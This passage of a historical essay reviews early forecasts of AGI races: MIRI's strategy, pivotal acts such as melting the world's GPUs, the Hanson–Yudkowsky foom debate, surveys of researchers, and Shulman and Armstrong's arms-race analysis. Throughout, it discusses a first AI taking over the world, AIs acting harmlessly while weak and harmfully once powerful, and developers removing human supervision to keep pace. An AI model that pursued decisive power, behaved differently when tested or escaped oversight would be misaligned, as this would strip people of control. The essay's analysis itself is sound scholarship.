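By 2010 the institute was considering a different kind of rival. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that a treaty restricting AI would be hard to enforce because of AI's benefits and the competitive advantage it would bring. They also wanted research on international cooperation, to avoid an arms race in which the winner might be whoever was most willing to sacrifice safety for speed. On this point they cited a 2009 conference paper by their colleague Carl Shulman.

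This is close to one of the six claims, that developers would hurry and take fewer precautions. It appears as a danger to avoid, in half a sentence near the end of a list, so it hardly counts as a forecast. But the institute clearly knew how such a race would work.

They also noticed some of what would later attract competitors. They listed advantages that earlier AI researchers had lacked, including rising research budgets at technology companies, enormous datasets, and hardware that made computation-hungry algorithms practical. They cited these as reasons AGI might arrive within a few decades. They could also have concluded that somebody richer would build it, but the paper does not.

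The institute was becoming more modest about its role. The authors wrote that it was too small to do all the necessary research and that it hoped to start programmes that others would continue. Its mission from 2013 was to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, and it put research, public awareness and advice ahead of building anything.

That October, Yudkowsky and MIRI's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, discussed their strategy with three sceptics: Holden Karnofsky, who advised donors on which charities to support; Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher; and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. The transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), is probably the best evidence of what MIRI then expected from other developers.

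Yudkowsky thought civilisation was not dealing with the problem and probably would not, so MIRI should "just go do it". He had never had much hope of approaching "a random AGI project 30 years from now" with results that would make its AI safe. He added that the successful project did not have to be in MIRI's basement, but it would have to be far more concerned about the danger than any existing AI project, and to have worked that way from the beginning.

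Whether a careful project has to stay ahead of its rivals depends partly on how late safety can be added. If safety has to be part of the design from the start, nobody can make a careless project safe when it is about to succeed, so a careful project has to be ahead. If safety can be added late, people can help whichever project is leading, and the order of finish matters much less. Steinhardt was closer to the second view. He thought that the more technical safety work people did in advance, the later a developer could add safety. Amodei also doubted that every component had to be safe from the lowest level up.

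Muehlhauser said the easiest and fastest route to AGI was probably a massive kluge (a clumsy assembly) of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms, built very differently from a system designed for safety. If he was right, the careful team would be slower and would need a lead large enough to make up the difference.

Amodei also imagined that within 10 or 20 years somebody, in practice probably Google, would build and sell a visual system about as good as the human cortex. He asked whether MIRI could use it in a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky was basically happy to use it if the module only learned statistical patterns from data and made no decisions about what the AI should do. They discussed Google as a supplier of parts. Three months later, Google bought DeepMind, whose stated aim was AGI.

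### A smaller machine that still needed a lead

In 2008 Yudkowsky considered AIs that choose not to grow past a fixed limit. He wrote that such AIs would make no difference unless they could defeat unlimited AIs or prevent people from building them, because someone would eventually build an unlimited one. The Task AI he proposed from 2015 onward answers this objection. It is also limited, but it would use one large intervention, which he called a pivotal act, to prevent people from building unlimited AIs.

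Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI in those years, recalled in a 2025 LessWrong discussion, *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, that one act people at the institute considered was melting all the world's GPUs, the chips on which most AI runs. When she suggested using AI to make billions of dollars, they told her that it had to be something much bigger. She also recalled that they expected the leading project to be far ahead. With such a lead, a Task AI could be much less efficient than it might have been and still do its work before anyone caught up.

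Limiting a system for safety uses up part of its makers' lead. If the limits make it ten times less capable, its makers fall behind by log₂ 10, or about 3.3, doublings. That is a little over three weeks if capability doubles every week, but more than three years if it doubles every year. The makers of a Task AI could therefore keep their lead only in a fast intelligence explosion or with an enormous head start.

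The act's effects also have to last. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had argued with Yudkowsky about strategy for years, objected in the same discussion that if somebody burned all the GPUs, everyone would start making new ones the next day.

In 2017 MIRI began to describe what it called a strategically adequate project, meaning one that people could reasonably trust to build the first AGI. Yudkowsky listed the requirements in a document written that November but not made public until 2022. The project's leaders had to be trustworthy and committed to the common good, its researchers had to take alignment seriously, and it had to keep its results and computers secure. It also needed enough computing power, talent and private insight to stay at least a year ahead of less cautious competitors.

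Since 2010, the requirements had expanded to include computing power as well as ideas, and they now specified how long the lead had to be. A project with a lead that long would have no close rivals, so an adequate project could exist only if one of the six claims turned out to be false. Judging by released models, no company has such a lead in 2026.

### Who was supposed to build it

The discussion on LessWrong began with whether the plan had been a good one, but soon turned to what it had been. Wei Dai (2025) first described it as MIRI building a Friendly AI "to take over the world" in order to reduce the risk of human extinction. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that this was not common knowledge and probably not true.

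Habryka relied largely on his own experience. He had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade, and he remembered three aims: to make progress on alignment, to create a public field that could help, and to improve the judgment of the people who would make the big decisions. He had picked up much the same strategy from the Sequences, a series of essays Yudkowsky wrote in the late 2000s.

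He also cited the 2008 chapter, in which Yudkowsky expressed little confidence that Friendly AI was easier or safer than enhancing human intelligence and said he might switch jobs if a better route appeared. He cited Shulman too, who had written about fourteen years earlier that one purpose of a small, careful team was to be able to stop and abandon a design it could not show to be safe. Habryka thought MIRI had done that after its years of confidential research.

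Taylor pointed to Yudkowsky's articles on Task AI and pivotal acts, published on Arbital, a website that explained technical subjects. In one, he warned that a Task AI would tempt its users for as long as they used it, which Taylor took as an admission that the plan would concentrate a great deal of power. Habryka read the same articles as advice to anyone who was going to build AGI anyway. Their examples included running uploaded human minds at high speed and preventing hostile superintelligences, perhaps only temporarily. Habryka did not think these acts amounted to taking over the world.

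The two disagreed less than it first seemed. Taylor said she had never claimed to know that MIRI meant to perform such an act itself. She said MIRI had certainly encouraged other people to think about one, but its secrecy made it hard to tell how much influence it expected to have.

One commenter posted a video of Yudkowsky from 2011 or earlier, and another linked to a 2001 mailing-list message and to *Creating Friendly AI*, as proof that he had held the plan from the beginning. Taylor found a passage saying that Yudkowsky usually spoke of MIRI, or "a functional equivalent", creating Friendly AI. Wei Dai then changed his description to a plan "to build a world-altering Friendly AI". After rereading some of the old debates, Habryka was more willing to believe that a number of people had argued for simply building it.

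The documents support Wei Dai's account of the early years. SIAI had a proposed design and a date for it, and in 2004 Yudkowsky wrote of his "current plans" in case he solved the harder problems. The documents are less clear after 2010, when the institute called itself too small for the research. By the end of 2013, both its mission and Yudkowsky's remarks allowed for someone else to build the AI. Habryka's memories start at about that point, so they are little evidence about earlier years.

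Wei Dai's explanation is that people at MIRI had different intentions, and that Yudkowsky was both the most eager to help build a world-altering AI and the most influential. This fits the evidence fairly well. The hardest period to judge is the four or five years when MIRI kept its research confidential by default. Habryka conceded that MIRI may have been much closer to trying to build the AI itself in those years.

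## Early forecasts of who would build AGI and how many would try

Nobody in the main early debate about this question expected only one group to try to build AGI. Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, held the debate in November and December 2008 on a blog they shared, with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller, another economist. The participants argued mostly about whether the first group to succeed would leave all the others behind. MIRI later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), "foom" being slang for a sudden intelligence explosion.

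### Dozens of firms and a one-year lead

Hanson's most detailed forecast was about whole-brain emulations. An emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and talk as that person would. He guessed that emulations would arrive before hand-programmed AI, probably in two to six decades.

He based his forecast on what investors would do. He thought the exclusive right to make emulations that cost less than most people's wages would be worth many trillions of dollars. But nobody would put a trillion dollars into a project with a 1 per cent chance of success, because anyone with that much money hears too many crazy proposals from clever-sounding people. Once an attempt cost less than a billion dollars, he expected dozens of groups to try. The arithmetic supports him, since a billion-dollar project with a 1 per cent chance of success breaks even if the prize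 is worth $100 billion, a small part of his estimate.

Having many projects would not be enough to produce close rivals. If 36 projects each had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 30 per cent, but the chance that two or more did would be only 5 per cent. Hanson expected the others to catch up by copying. He could not think of many different ways to build an emulation, and news of the first success would attract enormous investment, so he found it hard to see how the leader could be much more than a year ahead. The first team to build an emulation might not be the first to sell one or to make one cheaply.

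He expected something similar for AI in general. He thought the whole industry might grow very quickly if many developers followed common standards and sold to real customers, but he could hardly imagine one project getting far ahead of the rest. He put the chance of a single hand-coded AI suddenly going from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1 per cent, and he believed Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent.

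Shulman thought that a leader in brain emulation could turn a small lead into a huge one. It could run a copy of one of its own engineers for less than it would cost to hire a human expert, and with enough hardware it could run many millions of them. Those copies would find ways to make emulations cheaper still. Yudkowsky agreed that the leader would get its research at a lower price than everyone else. Hanson replied that the copies would not be so cheap, since a firm that kept them for its own research would give up the income from renting them out.

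Miller made a different objection, that the second firm could raise all the money it wanted if investors expected it to make a profit eventually, however much more the leader was earning. Shulman answered that this would work only if lenders could count on being repaid and governments did not seize the technology.

Miller's argument has held up well, since investors have financed several AGI developers at once. Shulman's has been tested less, because it applies only once a developer can replace most of its researchers with cheaper machines.

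### "Billion Dollar Bots"

Miller's guest post, "Billion Dollar Bots", explained how private money might pay for the first emulation. He imagined a group with $300 million to spend on hardware. The group would rent off-peak computing power rather than buy a computer, and if it needed only a thousand hours, it could use roughly $3 billion worth of machines.

This first emulation might be of little practical use, perhaps taking ten seconds to do one second's worth of human thinking. Its backers would accept a large loss for a place in the history books. But everyone knew that computing was getting cheaper, so people would realise years in advance that cheap emulations were coming and would transform the economy. Miller suspected that governments would then spend trillions trying to build them first.

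Nobody has emulated a human brain, and companies have spent far more on the race to AGI than governments have. But Miller was right about how expectations would affect spending. The largest cloud companies have raised their capital spending largely because of what they expect later models to do. He also foresaw that a developer would not need to own its computers, and OpenAI and Anthropic have rented most of theirs.

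### Which history to reason from

Hanson based his forecast on four times in history when, in his view, something new began to grow much faster than anything before it: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. If the pattern held, the next change would take a few years at most, and the world economy would then double every week to every month. He expected this rapid growth, but thought many firms and countries would share in it.

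Hanson thought gains were more unequal when the winners were harder to copy. Humans got far ahead of chimpanzees because chimpanzees could not copy human inventions. Later farmers and manufacturers could copy the first ones, whose leads were therefore much smaller. Britain, where the Industrial Revolution began, dominated the world for a time but never came close to displacing everyone else. He thought the leading nation in emulations might do about as well as Britain had.

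Hanson also gave the example of a small team that tried to improve its own tools. In 1962 the American engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build better computer tools, which would then help to build even better ones. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext to a thousand computer professionals. Engelbart saw how powerful computers could be long before almost anyone else, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, because most tools also need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of makers and users.

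Hanson listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. The gap tends to be larger if competitors have unequal resources, if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if the first to arrive can seize something valuable and defend it. Leaks and shared standards make it smaller. It also shrinks when competitors need inputs from one another, because the winner's suppliers then gain as well. Having more competitors brings the second best closer to the best. Yudkowsky agreed with every item but added how quickly a competitor's output makes that competitor better. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not.

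So the two broadly agreed on what creates a large lead but disagreed about which precedents AI would resemble. Yudkowsky thought only two things had ever taken over the world, the first molecule that copied itself and the human brain. He grouped self-improving AI with them and considered farming and industry much too small to compare with it.

He also argued that whether sharing can prevent a single winner depends on the technology. With some technologies, nobody gets far ahead even if everyone keeps secrets. With others, such as nanotechnology, he thought one developer would dominate if they all kept secrets but not if they shared. He thought AI was different from both, because even if every project shared its progress up to a certain day, one of them might make a discovery the next day that let it take over the world.

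Yudkowsky's argument therefore did not require rivals to start far behind. In one of his examples, the first state to run human researchers on computer chips is one day ahead. If advanced nanotechnology already exists, the researchers might within an hour raise their speed to a hundred thousand times that of a human, and an hour later to a million times. Yudkowsky also thought his argument would hold if the intelligence explosion took two years. Hanson pointed out that if others noticed the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a secret for two years was difficult but hardly unheard of.

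Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about whether AI developers could trade what their systems had learned. Yudkowsky thought AIs with different designs would store knowledge in forms the others could not read, so most developers would find it easier to let each system learn for itself. Hanson replied that academics start afresh because they get credit for papers, while commercial developers try much harder to share. He dismissed as fantasy the idea that raw data and the right mathematical design would be enough for human-level intelligence, and argued that an AI would also need to inherit much of what people already knew.

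Yudkowsky and Hanson were each partly right. The leading companies of 2026 train their own models and do not buy knowledge from one another, as Yudkowsky expected. But they use similar methods and chips, and researchers move between them, so a developer can catch up without access to a rival's model. Distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, comes close to the trade Yudkowsky thought unlikely. Hanson underestimated how much a system with a fairly general design could learn from data, but much of that data is human-written text, which contains a very large amount of human knowledge.

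In his closing post, Hanson asked how many powerful ideas about AI design remained to be found. If there were twenty and each doubled a system's effectiveness, together they would multiply it by 2²⁰, or about a million. Even that seemed to him nowhere near enough for one project to take over the world, and he saw no evidence that so many such ideas remained.

### Simultaneous invention

A planner in 2008 could also have looked up how often people invent the same thing independently. "Are Inventions Inevitable?", a 1922 paper by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made separately. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, for example, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on the same day in 1876. Ogburn and Thomas argued that inventions depend heavily on earlier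 ones, so once the earlier ones exist, several people may be able to make the next.

The sociologist Robert Merton took the argument further in 1961. He and Elinor Barber had studied 264 discoveries made more than once. Two people or groups had made the discovery in 179 cases, three in 51, and four or more in the other 34. Merton thought repeated discovery was the normal pattern in science. He argued that many discoveries appear to have only one author because other people who were close to making them gave up when they saw the result in print.

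SIAI's plan relied on a few deep ideas. If those ideas depended on mathematics and computer science that anyone could study, somebody else might find them too. Secrecy would stop others from copying SIAI's work, but not from making the same discovery independently. It might even encourage rivals to continue, since they would not know that somebody had already made it.

But these lists leave out all the discoveries that only one person made, so they cannot show how common simultaneous invention is. Merton's explanation for the missing cases is plausible but hard to check. The discoveries also fell within a single year in only about a fifth of his cases. In about a third they were ten years or more apart, which would have been plenty of time for the single-project strategy. A planner who knew this research should therefore have expected rivals with similar ideas, but could still have hoped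 to be years ahead of them.

### Two surveys

Soon after the 2008 debate, two groups of researchers surveyed people interested in AGI. Both asked about types of developer, but neither asked how many projects would compete or how close the competition would be.

The first survey, reported in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), covered 21 people at AGI-09, a specialist conference in Washington in March 2009. Eleven were academics, six of them doctoral students. Three led research at independent AI organisations and three at information technology organisations, and only two were researchers at major corporations. All but four were doing AI research.

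Participants estimated the probability of a bad outcome for humanity if the first AGI able to pass the Turing test (to pass as human in conversation) came from an open-source project, the US military or a private company seeking profit. Four put it above 60 per cent for all three developers. Most participants gave different answers for different developers, but they disagreed about which was the most dangerous. Only four gave the same answer for all three. The researchers did not ask them who would probably build AGI.

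Their answers about money are more useful. They estimated when AI would reach various milestones with ordinary funding and with an extra $100 billion a year. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, reports in its summary, *AGI-09 Survey*, that the extra money moved their predictions by only a few years. However, a typo sometimes changed the amount in the question to $1 billion.

Many survey participants thought that AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few dedicated people. Some expected a large influx of funding to slow progress, because researchers would spend their time on fundraising and administration. Several pointed to well-funded projects that had failed, such as Japan's Fifth Generation programme of the 1980s. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) add in *How long until human-level AI?*, the academic paper on the survey, that participants were especially doubtful about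 concentrating spending on a few approaches.

Some of the best evidence in the planners' favour is that people who worked on AGI, at a conference several months after the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate, shared SIAI's view that ideas mattered more than money. Goertzel and colleagues thought they were probably sincere, since they had the most to gain from a large increase in funding. But few of them worked for organisations with large budgets, and people in small groups may like to think that budgets matter little. AI Impacts also suspects that the attendees were unusually optimistic about how soon AGI would arrive. Such optimism fits well with the belief that only a few ideas are missing.

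The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that Bostrom directed, ran the second survey. It handed out questionnaires at a conference on machine intelligence on 16 January 2011 and got 35 back, a response rate of about 41 per cent. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) defined human-level machine intelligence as a system that could replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks. Participants gave a probability that each of the following would build it first: industry, academia, the military or government, a small independent group or individual, an open-source project, or some other group.

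Participants gave industry, academia and the military the highest probabilities of building AGI, with no statistically significant differences among the three. They generally gave lower probabilities to small groups and open-source projects. SIAI was a small independent group, so most participants would presumably have thought it less likely to succeed than a large organisation. One participant said that military projects draw on industry and academia. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested that states would quickly take over any breakthrough that looked strategically important.

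With only 35 participants, the poll could easily have missed a real preference for industry. If individual answers typically differed from the average by 20 percentage points, two averages would have to differ by about nine points for a standard test to detect the difference. Participants' backgrounds also varied, with six from philosophy, eight from computer science and engineering, and eight from AI and robotics among them. Sandberg and Bostrom called the poll informal and recommended treating it with great caution.

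The two surveys may not be fully independent evidence either. Anders Sandberg (blogging as Anders3) noted in *When will we get our robot overlords?* (2011) that people who answer such surveys seem to think about the subject in similar ways.

### A bestseller and a head count

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom looked at earlier races for important technologies, including the atomic bomb, which the Soviet Union tested four years after the United States. Based on these races, he thought the runner-up in AI might be a few months to a few years behind the leader.

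Bostrom then compared this gap with the time an AI might take to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that took hours, days or weeks, the first project would almost certainly finish before the next one began. If it took many years, several projects could go through the transition at the same time. If it took months, either could happen. He considered a slow transition the least likely, so he took the possibility of a single winner very seriously.

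He expected the size of the winning project to depend on the method. Brain emulation would need a lot of equipment and many specialists. A self-improving AI might come from a small team, or even one person, if most of the necessary research was already public and only one last insight was missing. So in 2014, a well-informed author still thought a group about the size of MIRI could build the first AGI.

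The book also has a chapter on multipolar outcomes, in which several powers with superintelligent machines coexist. Bostrom worried that machine workers would push human wages below what people need to live on, and that competition could leave little room for anything people value. He also thought such a world might later turn into a singleton. But the chapter describes life after superintelligence arrives, not a race beforehand like the one in 2026.

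In November 2017 Seth Baum, one of the researchers behind the AGI-09 survey, published a count of existing AGI projects. He found 45, with links to 30 countries, using suggestions from other researchers and public sources such as papers, project websites and conference proceedings. Most were at companies or universities and few had military connections. The three largest were DeepMind, OpenAI and the Human Brain Project, a European programme to model the brain.

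Baum's method could not find secret projects, and most of the 45 it found were fairly small, so the total is a poor guide to how many had a real chance. He also published the count almost a year after the end of 2016, so it is not evidence of what anyone foresaw. But his sources were mostly public, so someone who had looked a year earlier would probably have found much the same thing.

### Grading the first four claims

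The foresight grades below are judgments based on what people wrote and could look up, since no survey covered any of these claims directly.

| Claim | End of 2008 | End of 2013 | End of 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several serious developers at once | Expected, actionable | Expected, actionable | Expected, actionable |
| Funding in the billions | Stated | Stated, actionable | Expected, actionable |
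| Companies rather than states in the lead | Stated | Stated, actionable | Expected, actionable |
| Rivals close in capability | Stated, actionable | Stated, actionable | Stated, actionable |

Both sides in the 2008 debate expected several serious AGI developers. Yudkowsky had a low opinion of most AGI projects, but he thought they could destroy the world, so he must have thought some of them could succeed. He also hoped that his goal for Friendly AI would make it easier for several careful projects to cooperate. Few people were informed about AGI in 2008, and many of them knew one another, so their agreement is less impressive. But the AGI conference alone showed that more than one group was trying.

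In 2008 Hanson and Miller gave good reasons to expect funding in the billions, though only for emulations, and the AGI-09 participants doubted that large sums would help much. The prospect of such funding was harder to ignore by the end of 2013. *On the Eve of Artificial Minds*, an essay on brain-like AI, notes that the European Union announced a billion euros for the Human Brain Project in February 2013, and that Google began buying eight robotics and AI companies that December. At the end of 2015 OpenAI's backers pledged a billion dollars. By then it was reasonable to think that somebody would spend that much before AGI arrived, even though OpenAI's billion was only a pledge.

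Forecasters disagreed about whether companies or governments would lead AGI development. Hanson forecast that private firms would compete for customers and investors. Shulman doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the technology would leave it in private hands, and Miller expected governments to outspend everyone. The 2011 Oxford poll found no clear favourite. If industry had perhaps a one-in-three chance of leading, planners should have prepared for a rich corporate rival, but a forecast that companies would lead was still little better than a guess. By the end of 2016, the largest AGI projects were mostly private, which made corporate leadership more likely than the alternatives.

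The forecast that rivals would stay close to the leader never became the common view. Hanson put the gap at about a year, and rivals have stayed close partly for the reasons he gave, as information leaked and investors backed those who were behind. He deserves only part of the credit because he wrongly expected emulations to come first. Bostrom's range of a few months to a few years includes the gaps of 2026, but also gaps too large for rivals to count as close.

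People could still have acted on the claim in 2008. Hanson had published a serious argument for it, and Yudkowsky had no comparable evidence that a careful team would be more than a year ahead before the intelligence explosion began. Yudkowsky answered that even a one-day lead might be enough, which made the plan depend almost entirely on how fast the explosion would be.

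## Early warnings of an arms race between governments

While Hanson expected AI developers to compete for customers, other writers of the same period expected governments to compete for military power. They explained much more fully than anyone in the 2008 debate why a race would make its participants careless. Most of them were wrong about who would compete, but much of their reasoning also applies to companies.

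### A race with one winner

The year after the 2008 debate, Carl Shulman's *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009) started from a disagreement about regulation. Several authors wanted governments to slow AI research so that people would have time to make AI safe. Enthusiasts for rapid progress replied that this would fail because countries compete, and some cited unsuccessful efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Shulman examined how AI as capable as a skilled human differs from nuclear weapons, which affects how far the comparison holds.

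In 2011 Shulman and Armstrong took the comparison further in an extended abstract for a book of essays on the intelligence explosion. Stuart Armstrong was a mathematician who later worked with Bostrom at Oxford. They argued that ordinary advances in weapons rarely upset the balance between great powers. A country with slightly worse drones can still use older weapons, including nuclear ones, to deter an attack. An intelligence explosion could upset the balance, because the leader would pass through many generations of technology before anyone else's explosion began. A government might therefore launch an AI Manhattan Project to have advanced AI to itself for a few months or years. It could then start an intelligence explosion and safely disarm even nuclear-armed rivals.

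If a new generation of weapons normally takes ten years to develop, and an intelligence explosion makes research a hundred times faster, the leader would do fifty years' worth of research in six months. That would put it five generations ahead of a rival whose explosion was only beginning. If research became only twice as fast, the leader would do one year's worth in the same six months, and no nuclear power would have much to fear. The argument therefore depends on how much research speeds up. Yudkowsky's account of the first mover has the same weak point and closely resembles this argument, except that its first mover is a careful team instead of a government.

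Shulman and Armstrong also thought that building AI would be far more dangerous than building the bomb had been. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, Manhattan Project scientists considered whether it might set off a reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone. Their informal calculations suggested that this was extremely improbable, but a more formal analysis confirmed it only after the tests. So the political leaders of the time never had to decide whether to accept a serious risk to all human life in order to get a decisive weapon, and there is little historical evidence of what they would have done.

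A race to AI might push states to take more risk than the world as a whole should accept, because an accident would threaten all of humanity while the benefits of being first would go mainly to the winner. Shulman and Armstrong gave examples of possible risks. With more computing power, an AI could work faster or in more copies, but people could no longer supervise it in detail. An AI that makes decisions at such speeds needs very general methods, which make its behaviour harder to predict and limit. It might also seem harmless during testing, while it was weak, and cause great harm once it became powerful.

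They expected the lead to go to whichever power was most optimistic about the danger or cared least about it. This could happen even if every government were honest and sensible. If the real chance of disaster is 20 per cent, and each government's estimate contains a random error with a standard deviation of five percentage points, the lower of two estimates will average about 17 per cent and the lowest of ten about 12 per cent. The boldest competitor is likely to be the one that has underestimated the danger most, and its mistake tends to grow with the number of competitors. The abstract also outlined a simple game-theoretic model of such a race, which its authors and Bostrom developed into a paper in 2013.

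### Harder to police than the bomb

In some ways, states had better reasons to limit AI than to limit nuclear weapons. Existing nuclear powers can deter a new one and protect their allies from it. But an intelligence explosion in any country could kill everyone by accident or leave that country in charge of all the others.

Shulman and Armstrong nevertheless expected an AI treaty to be harder to agree and enforce than a nuclear one. Ordinary AI research brings enormous benefits, so politicians would be reluctant to restrict it because of a distant and uncertain danger. A bomb requires rare radioactive materials and large, specialised equipment, while AI research requires only skilled people and computers, which inspectors would have to monitor throughout a country. Governments that discover a breach of a nuclear treaty can still punish the state responsible, but a state that secretly completed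 an intelligence explosion might be too powerful to punish.

Their view of inspection has proved partly right. In 2026 the leading models require enormous numbers of specialised chips, housed in data centres that are hard to hide. But inspectors who find a data centre still have to work out what its owner is doing there. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk that draws on MIRI's research, proposes an international body to enforce a ban on large-scale AI training. The speaker acknowledges that telling benign AI work from dangerous work would be hard. He lists possible penalties for violators, from sanctions to destroying their infrastructure.

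The abstract ends its discussion of treaties with a more hopeful possibility. If early AI systems gave some powers a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe, those powers could use the systems to enforce safety rules, so that everyone could go slowly. The Task AI that Yudkowsky proposed four years later had much the same purpose.

The competitors in the abstract are all states. One reader asked Shulman in a comment whether a corporate arms race was also worth considering, citing IBM's Blue Brain and joking that IBM might destroy humanity. Blue Brain was a poor example, since it was a Swiss university's attempt to simulate brain tissue on an IBM supercomputer. The comment was a question rather than a forecast, but it shows that the idea of a corporate race could occur to a casual reader in 2011.

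The argument about risk would have applied to companies with few changes, since a company can also keep most of the gains from being first while everyone shares the danger. Shulman had heard Hanson make the case for many competing firms, so he probably left them out because he expected governments to step in before AI became powerful enough to matter. The abstract refers to strong incentives for states to control any system capable of starting an intelligence explosion.

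### Predictions of war over AI

The Australian researcher Hugo de Garis had predicted a race much earlier. *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (Finney, 1997), a mailing-list post from August of that year, summarised a magazine interview in which he said that the race to create superintelligent machines would be one of the main forms of competition in the next century.

De Garis became better known for predicting a war over whether to build such machines at all. In his 2008 conference paper *The Artilect War*, he called them artilects, short for artificial intellects. He expected humanity to split between Cosmists, who would want to build artilects, and Terrans, who would rather kill the Cosmists than risk human extinction. People who wanted to turn themselves into artilects would form another camp. He thought the war would come late in the twenty-first century and kill billions. He based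 the death toll mainly on extending a graph of deaths in major wars since Napoleon.

Some of the paper's other predictions are closer to the race of 2026. De Garis expected rival national projects to build artificial brains, much as the United States and Europe have separate space agencies. He thought the industry would become the largest in the world, and that its economic momentum would make it very hard to stop. He also wrote that neither the American nor the Chinese defence ministry could risk letting the other get ahead in intelligent robot soldiers.

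These guesses were good, but several others in the paper were bad. De Garis expected computers to store one bit per atom by about 2020, and thought artilects would be a kind of quantum computer that nobody has yet made practical.

De Garis is better evidence that someone could accept the danger and go ahead anyway. At the end of his talks, he asked audiences whether humanity should build artilects even though they might decide to wipe us out. The vote usually split between 60–40 and 40–60. He was directing a four-year project in China, with a budget of 3 million yuan (about $400,000 at the time), to build an artificial brain from 15,000 neural-network modules. SIAI worried mainly about developers who did not understand the danger, but de Garis expected billions of deaths and kept working. Still, his example was not enough to predict that people with similar fears would found companies worth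 a trillion dollars.

Two SIAI staff members, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, came closer to describing the later race. In their 2012 essay "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", they listed things that might speed up the arrival of AI, including the advantage of being first. They wrote that once AI seemed within reach, both political and private actors might devote substantial resources to building it quickly, which could provoke an arms race. Their account included the companies, spending and haste of the later race, and gave a reason for all three. But the passage is a short one in a list of possibilities, and they did not ask whether a small, careful team could win such a race.

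"Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk" (2013), a MIRI report by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, surveyed proposals for making AGI safe. Sotala and Yampolskiy noted that competition would encourage companies and armed forces to let AI systems act with less human supervision, because waiting for people to approve each decision is slow. A developer could therefore start with sensible limits on its AI and later remove them to keep up with competitors.

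### Would governments take over the private projects?

Brian Tomasik considered whether governments or companies would build AGI first in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013, updated until 2016). He thought there was a decent chance that governments would. He argued that the armed forces of powerful countries would not let private AI research continue indefinitely unless they were very naive. He expected the American military to confiscate the project from Google or Facebook at some point, if it was not already secretly ahead of them. He cited the Manhattan Project, the space race and ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, as evidence that the American government could make technical breakthroughs when it really tried.

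The original version, *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, which Tomasik posted on LessWrong, named Google and Goldman Sachs as the companies that might lose their projects. An investment bank was a plausible choice in 2013, since banks employed many mathematicians and used automated trading. But the change from Goldman Sachs to Facebook suggests that it was still unclear which companies would matter.

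Tomasik also added a remark by Sam Altman, who wrote on his blog in 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, that governments were "likely to out-resource any private company" once they became serious about superhuman AI.

So far, private companies have matched what governments once spent on such projects. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion in today's money. Parekh estimates that OpenAI alone has committed more than twenty times as much to computing power, though it has not yet spent most of it. Altman may still be right, because his remark was about what governments would do once they became serious.

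Tomasik allowed that AI research might stay private if an intelligence explosion happened before governments saw it coming, or if developers hid or moved to a country that would protect them. He still thought it reasonably likely that governments would end up controlling AI development, or at least working closely with Google.

These exceptions matter for the single-project strategy because a small team could keep a world-changing AI out of a government's hands only if it worked in secret, found a safe haven or finished before officials understood what it was doing. Otherwise its technical skill would not help much. A planner at SIAI who agreed with Tomasik and Shulman about governments therefore had another reason to hope for a sudden, local intelligence explosion.

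Some LessWrong readers doubted that governments would take over. One thought they might overlook AI until it was too late, since most were only starting to notice the internet. Another thought that many top programmers would rather earn $150,000 at Google doing something good than $200,000 from the American government doing harm. A third said that governments had trouble building ordinary websites. Someone else replied that governments could forbid private development of AGI, as they do with advanced weapons. The objections, particularly the one about programmers, have held up better than the essay's forecast, but they were quick comments, and nobody tried to estimate how likely a takeover was.

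Tomasik also briefly considered a race much like that of 2026, a "Wild West" of a dozen private developers. He thought an arms race between governments could easily be better, because so many developers might be unable to coordinate. Twelve competitors have 66 pairwise relationships to manage, compared with one for two competitors. He thought it more likely, though, that governments would take control.

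James Miller posted extracts from his 2012 book *Singularity Rising* under the essay. In one, an American president says a treaty with China is impossible because the Chinese programme has only twenty software engineers, so spies cannot get into it, and both sides would show inspectors a fake programme while continuing the real one. In another, the president orders an attack with a thousand hydrogen bombs because Chinese AI has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone and nobody knows where the programme is. These stories are deliberately extreme, but the assumption that twenty people could do the work makes them much worse. In a third, the Chinese programme is large enough for American spies to find and bomb.

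Some military officers already thought in terms of a race. Tomasik quotes a 2010 paper in which the philosopher David Chalmers described a discussion with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy. Their consensus was that the government would not try to prevent AI, because that would make a foreign power more likely to build it first. They thought Chinese AI would be much more dangerous than American AI. Qian heard similar fears in Washington in 2026.

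A friend warned Tomasik that writing about arms races might hasten one by alerting governments. He consulted people privately before posting the original essay and decided that the risk was small because films had already made the basic idea familiar. Others may have decided to keep quiet, so published texts could understate how many people expected a race, particularly among those who took the danger most seriously.

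### What earlier races suggested

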